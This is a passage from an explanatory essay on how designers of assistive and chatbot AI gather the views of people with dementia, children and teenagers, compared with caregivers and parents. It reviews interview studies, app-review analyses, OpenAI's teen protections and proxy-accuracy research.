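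Suppose the company surveys its users about a lock on reminders. The complaints it records depend on two things:

share who complain = share who mind the lock × chance that an objection reaches the survey

Suppose 60% of users mind the lock at every stage of dementia. If people with mild dementia answer for themselves and 90% of their objections reach the company, it records complaints from 54% of them. If caregivers answer for people with severe dementia and only 10% of the objections reach the company, it records complaints from 6%. But it would also record 6% if only 6.7% of those users minded and 90% of their objections reached it. These figures are invented, but a real company would have the same difficulty, because its survey measures only the product of the share of users who mind and the share of objections that reach the company.

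Other common measures could mislead the company in the same direction. A lock that lets only the son make changes will probably prevent some mistakes. He will complete the tasks, and he may well be satisfied with a system that keeps him in charge. Meng and colleagues therefore want evaluations to record whether users start interactions themselves, understand what the AI tells them, and ever dispute or change its suggestions.

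They don't claim that lost ability explains all of the silence. People may have lowered their expectations or got used to the system, and some may have met fewer obstacles because caregivers dealt with them. The best evidence for a real change of preference comes from a 69-year-old man with moderate impairment. He said he would once have been quite angry about getting so little information, but now felt himself slowing down, and "this kind of limited information is just right for me". He could compare his past and present wishes and say which he now held, so the company should take him at his word. We can't tell from his answer what the woman who does whatever she's told would say.

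Research on quality of life has a similar gap. *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* found that people with more severe dementia did not rate their own quality of life lower. But only people with mild or moderate dementia could give self-reports, so the finding can't be extended to those who couldn't answer.

One limit of the study is that the researchers interviewed different people at each level of impairment, all at one point in time, so they did not observe anyone's objections fade. Participants described their use of the systems from memory, and nobody checked their accounts against usage logs. The paper mostly uses phrases like "almost all" rather than counts to describe how common the complaints were.

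The interview guide for patients also included suggested prompts about refusals, repeated questions, required confirmations and risk reminders, which are similar to the mechanisms the researchers later reported. The researchers say they coded the transcripts without using the guide's headings, but the prompts probably made these features easier to find. The interviews are good evidence that such restrictions exist and that some capable people resent them, but they can't show how many people do.

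### From a caregiver's wish to a requirement

Meng and colleagues studied finished systems and did not trace who had asked for each rule. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) studied an earlier stage in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*. They interviewed 14 family caregivers and professionals, but nobody with dementia, about a home robot that would notice when someone with dementia was confused about the time or place. Ten of the 14 said that a caregiver should be involved in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk. Based on this, they recommended that robots should recognise when they can't handle an episode and notify the caregiver.

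That is sensible if someone is heading for the front door at three in the morning. It's less obviously right if she is making tea, and she might have told the researchers where she would draw the line. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, a review, found the same weakness in research on surveillance in nursing homes: residents' supposed views came largely from proxies.

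The caregivers in the robot study asked for control, but several also warned that correcting a confused person can cause distress. Akinrintoyo and Salomons concluded that the robot should sometimes do nothing. One professional valued clocks because they let people work out the time for themselves.

The clearest record of a specification changing comes from HomeSound, a Spanish project that planned to put microphones in the homes of frail older people to detect unusual sounds. In *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019) examined the project's aims using Critical Systems Heuristics, a set of 12 questions about matters such as who benefits from a system, who controls it, and who represents people it harms but does not involve. The team asked each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. The answers formed a "map"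 of the project, which they revised five times.

| Map | New input | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer's memory of talks with developers, charities and other non-profits, families and carers | Older people are the main beneficiaries, and the purpose is to increase their independence so that they can stay at home longer |
| 2 | Notes from earlier meetings and interviews | Families become primary beneficiaries too, and the purpose now includes "peace of mind for families" |
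| 3 | A social worker and a psychologist | The team recognises that the system provides security rather than independence, and adds carers' anxiety to the measures of success |
| 4 | A philosopher specialising in the ethics of technology | Autonomy becomes a primary aim |
| 5 | A computer security specialist | The team adds the risks of having microphones in the home, which may not be the best solution |
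| 6 | The work of turning the map into a standard requirements document | The team reclassifies some broader aims, including longer stays at home, as unrealistic |

Families can reasonably want peace of mind, but once providing it is one of the system's purposes, an extra alert can count as an improvement even if the older person hates it. Measuring success by carers' anxiety has the same drawback, since a system could reduce that anxiety by telling carers everything.

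The engineers' first map did mention independence, but they had assumed that the product would make older people more independent. A social worker and a psychologist pointed out that it wouldn't. The philosopher then raised the possibility that it could reduce older people's autonomy, because they should have the right to decide when to get help. Duboc and colleagues say nobody had challenged the developers' views on these matters before the exercise.

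None of the six maps included older people's own views, which the team was still collecting when it published the paper. So even autonomy was in the specification because an expert, the philosopher, thought it should be. The philosopher may well have been right, but the people who would live with the microphones might have asked for something more specific, such as an off switch in the bedroom.

### Caregivers who ask for something else

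In *Welzijn.AI*, van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025) asked stakeholders what they wanted from a Dutch monitoring system, and informal caregivers seemed to favour autonomy. The system is a voice chatbot that asks older people about their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood, and turns the answers into scores. In one workshop, four participants agreed that it should serve autonomy, privacy, independent living and voluntary use. Each then divided 100 imaginary dollars among possible requirements. The two participants in the role of informal caregiver both backed a robust portable design, speech recognition, and education for users and caregivers, all of which the researchers linked to independent living.

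This is weak evidence that caregivers put autonomy first. One of the two caregivers came from an association for informal caregivers, and the other was a robotics student standing in for one. The group had agreed on the four values before anyone divided money among the requirements. A worried relative also gives up nothing by supporting speech recognition. The requirement to ask users for consent at regular intervals is a better test, and the two caregivers disagreed about how much it was worth. One of them had earlier written a scenario about a son who lives far from his mother, worries that she will fall, and gets a notification when her routine changes.

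Van Dijk and colleagues separately showed a mock-up to 20 older people with an average age of 83, who ranked empathy first and transparency sixth among seven social qualities in a chatbot. They were not asked to rank autonomy, privacy or alerts, so the results don't show whether the caregivers in the workshop had represented their views accurately.

Singh and Martin-Hammond's *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (2026) offers a better comparison because older people and caregivers did similar tasks in separate groups. Three older adults who received care and six family caregivers imagined how future voice assistants could help. Each group attended four workshops over four months.

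Both groups prioritized quick access to information and emotional and social support. The caregivers also wanted help persuading older people to accept care. One imagined a video of Harrison Ford telling people it was fine to wear adult diapers. Another caregiver, who was also an older adult, said that by that age "a diaper is a diaper" and doubted that a film star was necessary.

The older adults talked about losing independence and feeling like a burden, and one wanted a "kill switch" in case the assistant went too far. Persuasion was not among their priorities. A designer who had talked only to the caregivers might have built the persuasion feature without learning that someone wanted a kill switch.

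The two groups shared many ethical concerns, however. Both worried about privacy, accuracy and cost, and neither wanted a pushy assistant. One caregiver said it was no use telling someone to drink a gallon of water a day when you were lucky to get eight ounces into them. The overlap may be partly because four of the six caregivers were older adults themselves. With only three care recipients, none of whom the paper describes as cognitively impaired, the study can show that caregivers sometimes want different features, but not how often.

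### Asking patients who find it hard to answer

The designers' questions in *From Dyad to Triad* (Rajpura and Meena, 2026) were harder than any the company wants to ask. The researchers worked with three stroke survivors and their three family caregivers at a rehabilitation centre in central India. Two of the survivors had aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. The survivors tried a system that reads brain signals while a person imagines moving a hand, then moves the arm with a motorised frame. The researchers wanted to know what such a system should explain to its users.

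They showed seven two-minute videos about a patient called Sunita, each ending with an unsolved problem, and asked what information would help her. The two doctors leading the sessions then used several techniques:

- They compared the technology to familiar things. A man who had not responded to technical questions about signal quality answered when a doctor compared it to a mobile phone signal. He wanted the system to "tell me what mistake I'm making".
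- They attributed awkward opinions to someone else. When a direct question about privacy met with silence, a doctor said that some sceptical people might worry about it, and one of the silent patients gave an opinion.
- They offered two choices, such as a small report or a big one.
- They waited 15 to 30 seconds for an answer.

The three patients wanted different things. One wanted a short report and another wanted a score for each exercise. Two wanted the machine to explain their errors directly, while the third preferred to hear about them from family. When a doctor's opinion and the machine's score conflicted, one man trusted the score and the other two sided with the doctor. A single "patient's view" supplied by a caregiver or clinician would have hidden these differences.

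Asking patients directly didn't prevent distortion. One woman said twice that she wanted a small report, but the facilitator concluded that patients wanted the full one. When a man said it was good for a machine to know his other thoughts, the facilitator, expecting a worry about privacy, asked someone else. One doctor suspected that patients were siding with doctors out of politeness, and told them, "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine." The researchers could catch these problems because they had recorded the sessions and labelled whether each preference came from the patient, came through a caregiver, or was produced by the two together.

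Rajpura and Meena argue that clinicians can't reliably stand in for patients, but they didn't test this by asking the doctors or caregivers to predict what each patient would say. They also had no comparison group without the videos and techniques. Caregivers stayed in the room throughout and could help after a minute of silence. A choice between two options can also produce an answer from someone who has no real preference. The researchers make no claim about stroke survivors in general.

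Even so, people with severe language difficulties gave usable answers about an unfamiliar, complicated machine. The company only needs to ask a woman with mild dementia whether her son should get a message when she goes out. It could show her a sample message, give her half a minute to think, and write down her answer before anyone sums it up for her.

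## What happens when parents speak for children and teenagers?

Suppose the company also sells a chatbot for families, and a father sets it up for his daughters, who are 7 and 15. The company asks him which topics to block, when to alert him, and whether he wants to read the girls' conversations. He has authority over both girls because he is their parent, whereas the son may have no legal power over his mother. Hardly anyone would object if the father blocked violent or sexual content for the 7-year-old.

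The girls' abilities are also growing, whereas the mother's are likely to decline. The father's answers will become too strict if nobody revisits them. He can't rely on his younger daughter's earlier wishes either, because she has never had a view on most of these questions. In the Bangladeshi study, parents and adolescents rated the adolescents' quality of life fairly similarly, but that is weak evidence of whether they would agree on who may read a private chat.

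### A right to be heard and a duty to guide

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives any child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the article does not give the child the right to decide. Article 5 protects parents' role in guiding their children, in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Nearly every country has ratified the convention, but the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has only signed it.

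In General Comment No. 25 (2021), the committee that monitors the convention applied it to digital technology, after consulting about 700 children and young people in 28 countries. The committee wants states to ensure that companies actively engage with children and consider their views when developing products. It accepts that parents may monitor what a child does online, if this is proportionate and suits the child's capacities. But it warns that careless monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

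The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives designers more specific instructions in its Children's Code, which covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. A company should assess the risks to children, seek the views of "children and parents (or their representatives)", and take those views into account in its design. The regulator expects larger organisations to consult in most cases, and a company that decides not to must be ready to justify its decision. If a service lets parents monitor a child, it should show the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. The father could therefore turn on monitoring, but the company shouldn't help him do it secretly.

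### What parents ask for

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child wanted to get past a school's internet filter. In others, the child wanted to fake an age online or write a really mean "roast". The parents explained what worried them, how the chatbot should have replied and what they would want to know about the conversation.

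| What parents wanted | Parents who mentioned it (of 24) |
|---|---|
| An alert about worrying activity | 20 |
| A chatbot that explains what is wrong with the request | 14 |
| A chatbot that asks what the child means or intends | 14 |
| The full transcript afterwards | 13 |
| A chatbot that refers the child to a parent or other family member | 10 |
| A summary afterwards | 8 |
| A chatbot that refuses and explains why | 6 |

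These parents wanted to see a lot of what their children did, but more than twice as many wanted the chatbot to explain the problem as wanted it to refuse. Twenty worried that a child's question might reveal harmful intentions, though one message from a hypothetical child is weak evidence of intent. Many of them seem to have realised this, since 14 wanted the chatbot to ask the child.

The counts may overstate what parents want on an ordinary day, because the researchers chose exchanges that had worried other parents. How much access parents wanted depended more on the child than on the topic. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, while parents of older ones tended to favour alerts. Some planned to monitor less as their children grew up, so that teenagers could ask for help on sensitive subjects without fearing that a parent would read the conversation. Others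 said safety should override privacy. Driscoll and colleagues did not interview any children, though they acknowledge that children are the ones who live with parental controls.

Parents of somewhat younger children had similar wishes. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) asked 10 US parents to imagine an AI playmate that could play characters in a child's make-believe. Seven wanted strong guardrails built in. Nine felt they would still have to keep their children safe themselves, by choosing settings, setting limits and monitoring the play.

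One parent wanted an alert if the child strayed from the agreed story or expressed very negative or "overwhelmingly positive" feelings. Nine of the ten parents feared that AI could weaken children's relationships with people, especially if a child became attached to it, and strong positive feelings could be a sign of that attachment.

The parents wanted to protect their children's freedom too. They thought children should lead the play, and one said kids needed to "grow their own muscles" by handling situations themselves. Like the son, they had interests of their own. Four liked the idea of AI keeping a child busy while they did something else, and one worried about feeling guilty if an AI played with their child instead.

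Half of the ten were against the idea overall. All ten were judging a product that did not exist, and they were an unusual group, since nine had a graduate or professional degree and seven lived in households earning at least $150,000 a year.

### What young people say

Teenagers have also written about AI without a researcher asking them. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, collected posts made on the Reddit forum r/teenagers from January 2023 to July 2026. Language models, with human review, sorted 11,083 posts about AI into eight themes. The odds that a post was mainly about personal control and safety rose by about 24% a year.

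One teenager wrote that a teacher had put their photo into an AI image generator without permission and planned to display the result. The student had objected but felt powerless because the teacher "currently holds authority over me". Another wanted to know how to persuade their parents to use AI less, and disliked that they shared family photos and personal problems with it. The parents in the two interview studies saw themselves as protecting children from AI, but these teenagers objected to how adults used it. Parental controls that limit what the 15-year-old tells a chatbot about herself would not stop her father from telling it about her.

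Some teenagers shared their parents' worries about attachment. One asked why "a robot" understood them better than their friends and family. Another had often turned to chatbots for emotional support and felt appreciated, but eventually decided it was like "talking to a mirror".

These posts show what some teenagers care about, but not how many agree. Nobody can verify the writers' ages, and teenagers who post on Reddit may differ from those who don't. The writers also weren't answering the questions researchers had asked parents, so a teenager who didn't mention transcripts might still hate the idea.

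For *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed eight young people aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers in Saudi Arabia. Some families shared one ChatGPT account, so parents could read their children's conversations. Parents expected this openness, but young people wanted to keep some sensitive subjects private.

One mother learned from the shared conversations that other children were bullying her child. In another interview, a child was uneasy about parents seeing the chat history and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats "because they could contain personal stuff". The mother needed to know about the bullying, but a child who expects a parent to read everything may stop writing about it.

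Parents and children also agreed about some things. Several children said they shouldn't give a chatbot family photos, as their parents had taught them. It's hard to know whether children who repeat a rule believe in it. Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed the first parent and child together at the parent's request, and the child's answers echoed the parent's. After that, they interviewed everyone separately.

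Some of the parents' wishes concerned upbringing more than danger. One parent didn't want children to ask ChatGPT about religion but allowed them to search Google, because its many confusing results would send them back to their parents or someone more knowledgeable. People designing a safety filter elsewhere would be unlikely to anticipate that request.

### When both sides judge the same thing

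A fairer comparison is between parents and their own children, asked about the same subject. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues did this in a 2016 survey of 249 pairs of US parents and children aged 10 to 17 about family technology rules. More children than parents thought there should be rules about what parents post about their children online. A company that asked only parents for rules would mostly hear about rules for children. The survey predates today's chatbots, and nobody seems to have asked parents and their own children about chatbot alerts or transcripts.

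Parental control apps provide a larger but messier comparison. These apps let a parent block websites, limit screen time or read messages on a child's phone. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, in *Safety vs. Surveillance*, searched 29,272 reviews in Google's app store and found 736 that children and teenagers aged 8 to 19 had written about 37 apps between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 76% gave one star, the lowest rating, and 14% gave five. The average was 1.79 stars, about one standard deviation below the 3.66 average for all the other reviews, which the researchers presumed came from parents.

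The true gap between parents and children is uncertain, for several reasons:

- People tend to write reviews when they feel strongly, and a furious teenager has more reason to write one than a teenager who barely notices the app.
- Most parents chose the app they reviewed, while most of the children seem to have had it forced on them.
- The researchers compared the children's reviews of 37 apps with other people's reviews of 66. Some of the extra 29 were a different kind of product, such as anti-theft apps.
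- One app supplied 29% of the children's reviews.

Of the children's one- and two-star reviews, 35% complained about excessive restriction and 23% about privacy. Children complained that the apps blocked homework sites or, in one case, "wouldn't let me look up puppies". None complained that an app had kept them from something inappropriate. Parents can't easily learn about these failures from their own screens, because a blocked homework site may look to them like a working filter.

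A 15-year-old claimed to have bypassed an app in under five minutes. Another child had found ways around a pornography filter but chose not to use them, to keep the parents' trust.

About a fifth of the reviews gave three stars or more. Some of these children liked the help managing their time, and a few teenagers had installed an app on their own phones to control their own habits. Others said that without the app their parents would never have let them have a device. So not all the children opposed limits. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of such apps, in which 89% of the features supported parental control and only 11% helped teenagers regulate themselves.

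### Designs that both sides accepted

In *Protection or Punishment?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied which designs parents and children liked. They examined 58 popular Android apps and 3,264 reviews by both groups. Apps with similar purposes differed in how finely parents could adjust them, how much information they gave the child, and whether they helped the family talk.

Parents and children both disliked all-or-nothing parental controls. Children felt watched and cut off, and one pointed out that parents who read a child's messages also read the messages of friends who never agreed to it. Many parents found so much information useless. "I don't want to know everything!" wrote one, who only wanted to keep their son away from the worst of the internet. But reviewing every app or video separately took too long, especially for working parents. Both parents and children preferred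 a middle option, such as alerts only for unusual activity, or limits by category that loosened as the child got older.

Children also responded well to explanations. One child disagreed with an app's reasons for blocking websites, but wrote that "at least they tried to show some respect!" Another loved a feature that had the family set the rules together and let the child send a request when a restriction seemed unfair.

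Only 6% of the parental control apps explained why they had blocked something, and 54% gave the child no way to negotiate. In nearly a third, children could not see how their parents were monitoring them.

Some parents and some children liked these designs, but the reviews don't show that a parent and child in the same family would agree on one. Some parents rejected compromise altogether. One wrote, "I pay the bills. I control the phone." Another argued that children don't need privacy on social media because people prey on them there.

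### Who wrote the rules for teenagers?

AI companies have had to choose between these demands. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its main rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" and treat "teens like teens", without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

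*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Users enter it automatically if they give an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI had earlier said that it would use the under-18 settings when it was unsure of someone's age, and let adults prove theirs. Some adults will therefore face restrictions meant for teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens also has stricter rules about relationships, under which the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

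A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and change some settings. Either of them can choose study hours, when the chatbot guides the teenager through a problem step by step. The parent can also receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations", which now include some related to eating disorders, though OpenAI says it limits what the notifications reveal. They give parents less than the full transcripts the 13 parents wanted, and are closer to the middle option that both sides liked in control apps.

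A rough calculation shows what such a compromise could achieve. Suppose a teenager has 10,000 conversations, of which 20 involve serious danger. An alert system catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- correct alerts = 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alarms = 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200

Only 18 of the 218 alerts (about 8%) would be about real danger, so a parent who treated each one as proof of trouble would usually be wrong. But the parent would learn of 18 of the 20 dangerous conversations, along with roughly 200 harmless ones. With full transcripts, the parent could read all 9,980 harmless conversations. These figures are invented, and a real system might do much better or worse, but they suggest that the accuracy of the alerts matters to the teenager as well as to the parent, since every false alarm exposes something private.

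OpenAI names several groups that helped with its rules for teenagers. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the December 2025 principles. A council of experts on well-being contributed to the guidance on parental controls and notifications, and a network of doctors helps evaluate the models. OpenAI names no teenagers or parents among those it consulted about the principles. The August announcement presents four young people who have built things with AI as examples of good use, not as advisers on the rules.

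On the public record, professionals spoke for both teenagers and parents. The association's chief executive said that young people's use of AI should be "thoroughly supervised" and discussed with trusted adults. Some of the teenagers who reviewed control apps might have agreed about the discussion but not the supervision. OpenAI may have asked teenagers or parents without making it public. Companies often do user research without publishing it, and the assessment that the UK code calls for need not be public either.

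OpenAI rewrote the whole Model Spec in October 2026. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. That suggests continuity, but the judgment is too general to show that every rule for under-18s survived unchanged. A teenager's agency and safety can also conflict, so it matters whether the 2025 promise to put safety first still applies when they do.

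Other companies' controls tend to be less precise. Driscoll and colleagues describe the tools from Google, Apple and Microsoft mainly as ways to decide whether a child can use AI at all. Some countries leave nearly everything to companies and families. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Alzahrani and Sharma found no law dedicated to AI and no special rules for a minor's consent in the data protection law.

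US lawmakers have considered going further than parental controls. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. As introduced, the ban would apply even if a parent approved of their child using one.

Six weeks earlier, Hawley had chaired a Senate hearing on the harm chatbots can do. The witnesses were three parents, a psychologist from the American Psychological Association and a representative of Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology. Two of the parents had lost teenage sons to suicide. Nobody was better placed to speak for those boys, and it would be wrong to dismiss such testimony as overprotectiveness. But no teenager testified about what companion chatbots offer, how easily young people would get around a ban, or what might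 have led them to tell an adult that something was wrong. The senators' offices may have heard from teenagers in private.

### Who should have the last word?

The case for parental authority begins with parents' legal and moral duties to their children and the fact that they must cope when something goes wrong. They also usually know a child's temperament and history better than any company could. Children may also want things that harm them. A lonely 13-year-old, for example, may most want to keep a chatbot that is making the loneliness worse. One father in the pretend-play study worried that nobody knew what the results of using AI would be and that "you can't take them back". If he is right that some harms are permanent, caution makes sense even before there is proof.

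Weakening parents' control doesn't necessarily give control to children, either. If the father doesn't choose the settings, the company will, and it earns money from people who use its products. Families also differ in their beliefs, and the UN convention protects parents' right to guide a child in matters of religion in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities. A company that ignored the Saudi parents' wishes would replace their idea of a good upbringing with its own.

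The case for hearing from children is just as strong, because they live with the rules and know things their parents don't. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Parents who don't know that their teenager uses a product can hardly give a reliable account of what the teenager needs from it. In one of the reviews that Wang and colleagues analysed, a child described an online friend as the only thing that had prevented suicide during a severe depression, and was terrified that an app would end the friendship. A well-meaning parent who saw only hours of messaging might have blocked the messages.

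Parental control can also fail to keep teenagers safe. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers in which more parental control was associated with more online risk. Parents may have tightened control because their children were already in trouble, so the survey can't show that control caused the risk. But strict rules don't protect teenagers who evade them, and teenagers who never make their own decisions get no practice at it. Some parents are also a danger to their children. A teenager with a violent father might ask a chatbot where to get help, and alerting the father could make things much worse.

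For most settings, the two cases are compatible. A parent can listen to the child before making the final decision, which is roughly what Article 12 requires. The father might keep the filter on his 15-year-old's chatbot but unblock a homework site once she tells him about it. He can reasonably make nearly all the decisions for the 7-year-old, though she can still tell him that a character in the game frightens her.

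Parents' and children's interests conflict over confidentiality, because a parent can't have full access to a child's conversations if the child is also to have somewhere private to ask for help. A father who wants to read everything his daughters discuss with an AI has a much stronger case with a 7-year-old than with a 15-year-old. The 15-year-old has a good claim to keep ordinary conversations private, and her father has a good claim to know if her life is in danger. An alert limited to serious danger respects both claims, as long as she knows about it in advance and the company has somewhere else to send it when telling him would put her at risk.

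## Which users really cannot answer, and what is known about them?

If the company also sold its assistant to nursing homes, some of its users would no longer speak, but others might still be able to answer for themselves. The company might nevertheless question every resident's family instead, as researchers sometimes do. For *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia*, van der Weide, Lovink and colleagues (2025) studied how people with dementia experience support for their autonomy by interviewing 12 relatives and 12 professionals at a Dutch nursing home organisation. They observed the residents but did not interview them, citing the residents' "cognitive condition". Yet one professional said of a resident who liked to eat, "she tells me", and staff kept asking residents what they wanted, sometimes so often that residents found it tiring.

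In *The validity of the Meaning in Life in Persons with Dementia Questionnaire* (2025), legal representatives and relatives consented for nursing home residents who lacked the capacity to consent, but the residents answered the questions themselves. Interviewers reminded them several times what the interview was for, and stopped if a resident showed resistance.

Research on intellectual disability has the same problem. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 49 studies and found that most had left out people with moderate or severe disabilities, often because of limited verbal abilities that were "sometimes presumed, sometimes tested". The review does not report how often they were merely presumed. It points out that researchers cannot find out where the ability to answer ends if they routinely exclude the people near the limit.

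### Questions that more people can answer

Kooijmans and colleagues collected 74 suggestions for making questionnaires easier for people with intellectual disabilities, and rated their confidence in each. The table lists some of the most useful.

| Adaptation | Confidence | Why it helps, or what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offer no more than three answers, or five for people with borderline to mild disability | High | People cope better with fewer options |
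| Include "don't know" | High | People who don't understand are less likely to pick an answer at random |
| Ask a yes-or-no question, then "a little or a lot?" | High | More people understand yes-or-no questions than any other kind, but some may tend to say yes |
| Tie the question to a familiar event | High | It helps people remember the period in question |
| Check beforehand that the person understands the answer options | High | There is little guidance on how to check |
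| Replace abstract ideas with concrete ones | Moderate | Experts agree, but few studies have tested it |
| Add pictures | Moderate | A picture can confuse someone who doesn't recognise it |

The best-tested advice is about the number of answers. Much of the rest comes from clinical experience, and some "high" ratings are based more on common sense or good research practice than on experiments. Even so, most of these changes require few resources and are unlikely to do harm.

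The company's question, "Should the assistant monitor your outings?", is abstract. The company could instead ask the mother, "Yesterday you walked to the shop. When you do that, should your phone tell your son?" She could answer yes, no or don't know. If she says yes, the company could then ask whether the phone should tell him every time or only after dark. It could check that she has understood simply by asking her to explain in her own words what the phone would do.

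The review also recommends a neutral interviewer who tells people that their carers won't see their answers. It warns that repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. So if the company asks about the alert in two opposite wordings, to check whether she says yes to everything, it should leave some time between them.

These recommendations mostly apply to people with borderline to mild intellectual disabilities. No rewording will be enough for people with the most severe disabilities, because any questionnaire requires more reasoning and comprehension than they have.

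### How far into dementia can people say what they want?

In people with dementia, the ability to answer factual questions seems to decline after the early stages, while the ability to answer questions about preferences stays more stable, according to *Shared decision‐making on a ‘life‐and‐care plan’ in long‐term care facilities*, which cites work by the gerontologist Carol Whitlatch. The mother may forget whether she went out on Tuesday and still say every time that she doesn't want anyone following her. She may therefore have a reliable view of the alert even if she fails a memory test.

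In the best-known study to test this directly, published in 2001, Feinberg and Whitlatch twice interviewed 51 people who had scored between 13 and 26 on the usual 30-point test of memory and thinking. The participants answered consistently about their preferences for daily life and their part in decisions. Scores in the low teens usually indicate moderate dementia, so the evidence covers people well beyond the mother's stage.

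The nursing home residents who answered the questionnaire about meaning in life averaged 17.59 on the same test. Their answers to related questions fitted together well, with an internal consistency of 0.86 (out of a maximum of 1) for questions about finding life meaningful and 0.92 for questions about a lack of meaning. Residents who agreed with everything would have scored high on both sets, but the averages were 1.96 for meaning and 0.46 for lack of meaning, which is good evidence that most of them weren't simply saying yes. These results don't show whether they would have given the same answers a month later.

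People with milder dementia can also answer questions about difficult subjects. For *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool*, 38 people with early-stage dementia answered questions about their values and end-of-life preferences, and skipped very few. Their average concern about being a burden was close to that of healthy older people (11.49 against 11.13, on a scale from 3 to 15).

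Complicated questions may be harder for people with cognitive impairment to answer. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* used several methods from health economics, including the standard gamble, which asks people to choose between living in their current health and taking a treatment that might cure or kill them, at varying odds. Patients with cognitive impairment gave answers that bunched near the two ends of the scale, while other patients' answers mostly clustered near perfect health. But only 11 patients had an impairment, and the two groups did not differ noticeably when asked how many years of life they would give up for better health.

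Twenty patients in that study had trouble with at least one method, and at least nine of them had no cognitive impairment, so some of the difficulty was clearly in the questions. *Elicitation of quantitative, choice-based preferences for Person-Centered Care* describes a simpler approach, a planned survey in which people with mild cognitive impairment or early to mid-stage dementia compare two things at a time. Researchers can then check whether the answers are consistent. If someone prefers a walk to music and music to television, but television to a walk, the answers don't yet show a clear preference.

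The evidence suggests that many people with moderate dementia can state simple preferences. Much less is known about people who score below the low teens.

### Nobody can test a proxy on someone who can't answer

If a resident can't answer even the simplest question and the company asks his daughter instead, no one can check her accuracy by comparing her answers with his. Studies that measure a proxy's accuracy this way have to use people who can answer, but proxies matter most for people who can't. The 68% accuracy figure for treatment choices, for example, doesn't directly measure the accuracy of relatives of people who have lost the ability to choose.

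Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life*, made a different comparison, using a US survey of people diagnosed with lung or colorectal cancer three to six months earlier. Of the 6,471 respondents, 5,460 were patients and 1,011 were proxies for other patients, mostly spouses or children. The survey scored physical and mental health on scales with a US population average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

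Proxies reported worse health, by 6.7 points on the physical scale and 6.0 on the mental scale. That may be because their patients were sicker. They were certainly older (31% were 80 or over, against 11% of patients who answered for themselves), and twice as many had had a stroke. The researchers therefore adjusted for age, education, stage of cancer, other illnesses and several other things. The gap barely moved:

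- Physical health: 5.8 points lower (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6)
- Mental health: 5.8 points lower (5.0 to 6.6)

Both gaps are larger than 5 points, which the researchers consider clinically important. Earlier cancer studies, in which patients and their proxies both rated the patient, generally found small differences.

It would be wrong to conclude that proxies underrate people who can't answer by 5.8 points. The adjusted gap has two parts:

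gap = (proxy's report − what the patient would have said) + (what the patient would have said − what similar patients did say)

Only the part in the first brackets is proxy error. If the patients with proxies would have given the same ratings as similar patients who answered for themselves, the proxies' ratings were 5.8 points too low. If they would have rated 4 points lower than those similar patients, the proxies' ratings were 1.8 points too low, and if 8 points lower, 2.2 points too high. The survey results are consistent with all three possibilities.

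The adjustment probably didn't capture every relevant difference between the two groups, so we can't assume the whole gap is error. Roydhouse and colleagues knew whether a patient had heart failure, for instance, but not how bad it was. Everything they adjusted for, together with whether a proxy had answered, explained only 16% to 17% of the variation in scores. They suggest that the patients with proxies may have been sicker in ways the survey missed, though they also consider proxy bias a possible explanation.

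Studies of dyads avoid this problem but assume that a proxy who is slightly too pessimistic about someone who can talk will be off by about the same amount once that person can't. The error could instead grow or shrink. A daughter whose father can no longer correct her may lose track of how he feels, or she may start watching him more closely. Researchers could follow the same families as the illness progresses and see whether the proxy's error grows, but they would still have to guess what happens after the last interview the patient can give.

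The cancer survey also shows how loosely people use the word "unable". When patients couldn't respond, the interviewers asked them whether someone else could answer and whom they would choose. So at least some patients who were too ill for a long telephone interview could still say who should speak for them.

### What people show without words

Someone who can't answer a question may still reach for one thing and push another away. These signs don't depend on language, though someone else has to interpret them.

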